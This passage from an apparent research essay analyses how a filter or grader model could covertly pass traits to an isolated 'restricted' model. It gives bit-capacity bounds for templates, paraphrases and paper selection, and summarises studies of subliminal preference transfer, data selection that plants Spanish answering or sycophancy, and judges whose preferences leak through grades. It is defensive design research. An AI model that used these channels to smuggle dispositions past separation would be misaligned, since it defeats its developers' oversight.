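
The added term is whatever the grades reveal about authors beyond what the records contain. Other open routes add similar terms.

A different limit applies to what the records reveal about the filter. Entropy, written H, measures freedom of choice in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 16 has 4 bits. H(record | paper) is how uncertain the record remains to someone who has read the paper but doesn't know which filter wrote the record. Then

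I(filter; record | paper) ≤ H(record | paper).

If the paper completely determines the record, the right-hand side is zero and the record reveals nothing about the filter.

It is hard to keep both limits low, because copying a paper word for word keeps all its rhetoric, while rewriting it freely can add much of the filter's own character. The safest entries are ones the filter can copy and that contain little rhetoric, such as a sample size or a hazard ratio.

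### Counting the filter's choices

The table shows the capacity of a simple template for clinical trials.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| Comparator | 50,000 | 15.6 |
| Outcome | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Type of effect, such as a hazard ratio | 8 | 3.0 |
| Estimate and both ends of its interval | 1,000 each | 29.9 |
| Sample size | 16,384 | 14.0 |
| Total | | 91.4 |

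A filter that could freely choose every entry would control about 91 bits per record. With one record from each of 2 million papers, that comes to 183 million bits, or 23 megabytes.

The filter would lose nearly all of this freedom if it only pointed to a place in the paper for each field, and a simple program copied the value from there and checked it against the paper's tables and the trial's registration. If the rules also required the registered main outcome, any two competent filters would produce the same record. The Knowledge Units of Schuhmann and colleagues take the opposite approach by avoiding the original wording.

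Mistakes that the checks miss restore some freedom. If one record in 1,000 contains such a mistake, and the mistake could be anything, the choice of which records to get wrong carries about 0.01 bits per record, and the choice of what to put in them carries about 0.09.

Free paraphrase gives a filter far more choice. Gisler and colleagues had their teacher model generate 15 or 16 paraphrases of each unrelated sentence and trained the student on about ten. If a filter had 16 equally likely paraphrases for each sentence, its choices could carry 800 bits of information in a 200-sentence paper.

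| Method | Bits per paper | Bits for 2 million papers |
|---|---|---|
| Free paraphrase | 800 | 1.6 billion |
| Template, filled in freely | 91 | 183 million |
| Template, copied and checked, with rare errors | 0.1 | 200,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and a filter that wasn't encoding a message would pass on less information. How much of a trait gets through is also hard to predict. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), models that learned from another model's summaries picked up almost all of its preference for whales but none of its preference for giraffes.

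Whether 200,000 bits is few enough depends on what might be transferred. That is about 4,000 words of plain text, so a general language model's whole understanding of people almost certainly wouldn't fit. A simple preference would fit easily, because picking a favourite from five animals takes only 2.3 bits. Limiting capacity therefore protects much better against transferring broad abilities than against transferring dispositions.

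### Separate model families and the choice of papers

Using separate model families would weaken most of the subliminal effects that researchers have found. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by OLMo teachers that favored cats, dogs or tigers, and the students named those animals no more often than before.

Models with different product names can still share an origin, though. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and Anthropic's explanation is that both probably started from the same saved model. Developers would need to know the training history of both models in the pipeline.

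A restricted model trained from scratch avoids shared weights, but it lacks the command of language of an existing model. If it saw only structured claims in training, it might not be able to read a question in ordinary English.

Separate families do not protect against a biased choice of papers. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that choosing examples from an ordinary dataset can plant a behaviour that none of the examples display. To plant the habit of answering in Spanish, they measured how much more probable each response became when a model had instructions to use Spanish:

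score = log P(response | instructions, prompt) − log P(response | prompt).

The dataset consisted of pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and contained no Spanish. A student model trained on only the pairs in which the preferred response had the largest advantage in score still answered in Spanish. Each pair favoured answering in Spanish only slightly, but thousands of these slight effects added up. The chosen pairs also worked on students from other model families. Hu and colleagues used the same method to make several models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear.

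Both teams selected the data deliberately and used preference pairs. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that selection may be less effective with ordinary training text because its examples vary less. A filter that rejected papers for poor quality would probably have a much weaker effect, but its preferences would still affect millions of decisions. Accepting or rejecting each of 2 million papers can convey up to 2 million bits, ten times what remains in the copied and checked template.

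A fixed rule, such as including every registered trial with published results, would remove this freedom. It would also include some badly run trials, so the template would need fields for features such as blinding and drop-out rates.

### Grading by a general model

Developers may want a general model to grade the restricted model's answers because that would be cheap. The grades could influence the restricted model even if it received none of the grader's text.

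Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of one Qwen model as student and judge. The student wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The researchers prompted the judge to love a particular animal and scored each continuation by how much more probable that prompt made it. They then trained the student to prefer the highest-scoring continuation to the lowest. Its preference for the animal rose, but fell when they trained with the labels swapped. The effect was weakest for pandas.

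Choosing both the best and the worst of five continuations allows 20 possible results, so each comparison can carry 4.3 bits, not the one bit that Magistrali and colleagues describe. Their largest training sets had 30,000 comparisons, so the judge's choices could carry at most about 130,000 bits. That is less than the 200,000 bits in the copied and checked template, which confirms that a low limit on bits does not rule out the transfer of a preference.

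Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a common form of reinforcement learning in which a student model learns only from the scores a judge model gives its attempts. The students wrote numbers or invented words, and the judges preferred particular animals. A clear effect appeared in 17 of the 46 combinations of model, text and animals they could test. The effects were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale, which is within the range they found, changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. When the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, undesirable dispositions could also reach the students' answers.

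A grader can also visibly influence a model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. Like a restricted model, it was supposed to have only the knowledge in its training text. To teach it to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate its answers. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but they acknowledge that this feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles, the list-style articles common on the web.

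That observation is about style and doesn't show that knowledge of the modern world passed through the grades. But a grader could reward a restricted model for writing in a style that people find convincing. Levine and colleagues hope to use models trained on old text as judges.

Their work on the training text shows how much can be lost without a capable general model. Modern systems transcribed scanned pages more accurately than older software but sometimes inserted modern facts. A model trained on the older software's transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%, recovering more than half of the loss without a general model.

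If the filter doesn't grade the restricted model, developers could score its predictions against measurements it hasn't seen, such as the results of later trials. This works for factual predictions but not for judging whether an experiment is well designed. Human graders could judge that, but their grades would contain information about what people approve of.

### Queries after training

The filter could also influence the restricted model after training, for instance if the restricted model could query it for an explanation of a new paper. Lampson's rule is that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. Each of the filter's replies would therefore need the same fields and checks as the original records. Sending new papers in batches would be simpler, but the restricted model would always be somewhat out of date.

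Users might want a general model to turn their questions into template entries and the restricted model's answers into readable prose. This would undo much of the benefit of separation, because a system that has learned what people find convincing would write the text they read. A simple program could instead turn the fields into plain sentences, though the answers would read awkwardly.

Isolation also means limiting what the filter learns about the restricted model. If developers repeatedly adjusted the filter to improve the restricted model's test scores, they would select for whatever influences that model, including patterns nobody can see in the records. But ignoring the scores entirely might leave faults in the filter unnoticed. A reasonable compromise would be to have people trace each fault to a specific error and correct the template or the checks.

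### Clean-room software

Software companies use a similar separation to copy a product's functions without infringing its copyright. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. A lawyer checks the specification for copyrighted material, and a second team, which has had no contact with the first, uses the specification to write a new program. Phoenix Technologies used this method to make its own version of the IBM personal computer's BIOS, the built-in program that starts the machine.

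Clean-room development shows that a narrow, carefully checked document can contain enough information for useful work. But the lawyer who checks it looks for copied material, which is visible on the page, whereas a trait in a set of records may not be visible. The second team also only has to be ignorant of one product's code, while the restricted model is supposed to contain no information about people in general.

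The method does not protect a company against patents either, because a patent covers an invention even if the second team invented it independently. Similarly, isolating the two models does not keep knowledge about people from the second model when that knowledge is part of a scientific finding.

### What isolation cannot do

Isolation does not correct the filter's errors. Lampson distinguished a program that leaks from one that does its job badly, and he saw no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program. If the filter assigns a result to the wrong dose, the mistake reaches the restricted model through the approved route. Isolation may also make such errors harder to fix, because the restricted model can't send queries about a doubtful record.

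Isolating the models also cannot remove the traces people have already left in the facts, such as the gap in published z-scores or the large share of company trials that test drugs. Copying and checking the facts would preserve these traces exactly.

A capable restricted model could also work out things about people that no record states. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left the problem of inferring forbidden information from permitted information outside their theory. The data processing inequality doesn't solve it, because it limits how much information the records supply but not how well a model reasons from that information. For example, records of each treatment's side effects, dosing schedule and drop-out rate contain a good deal of evidence about what people will tolerate. A weak model might learn only the drop-out rates, but a stronger one trained on the same records could infer why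 patients dropped out.
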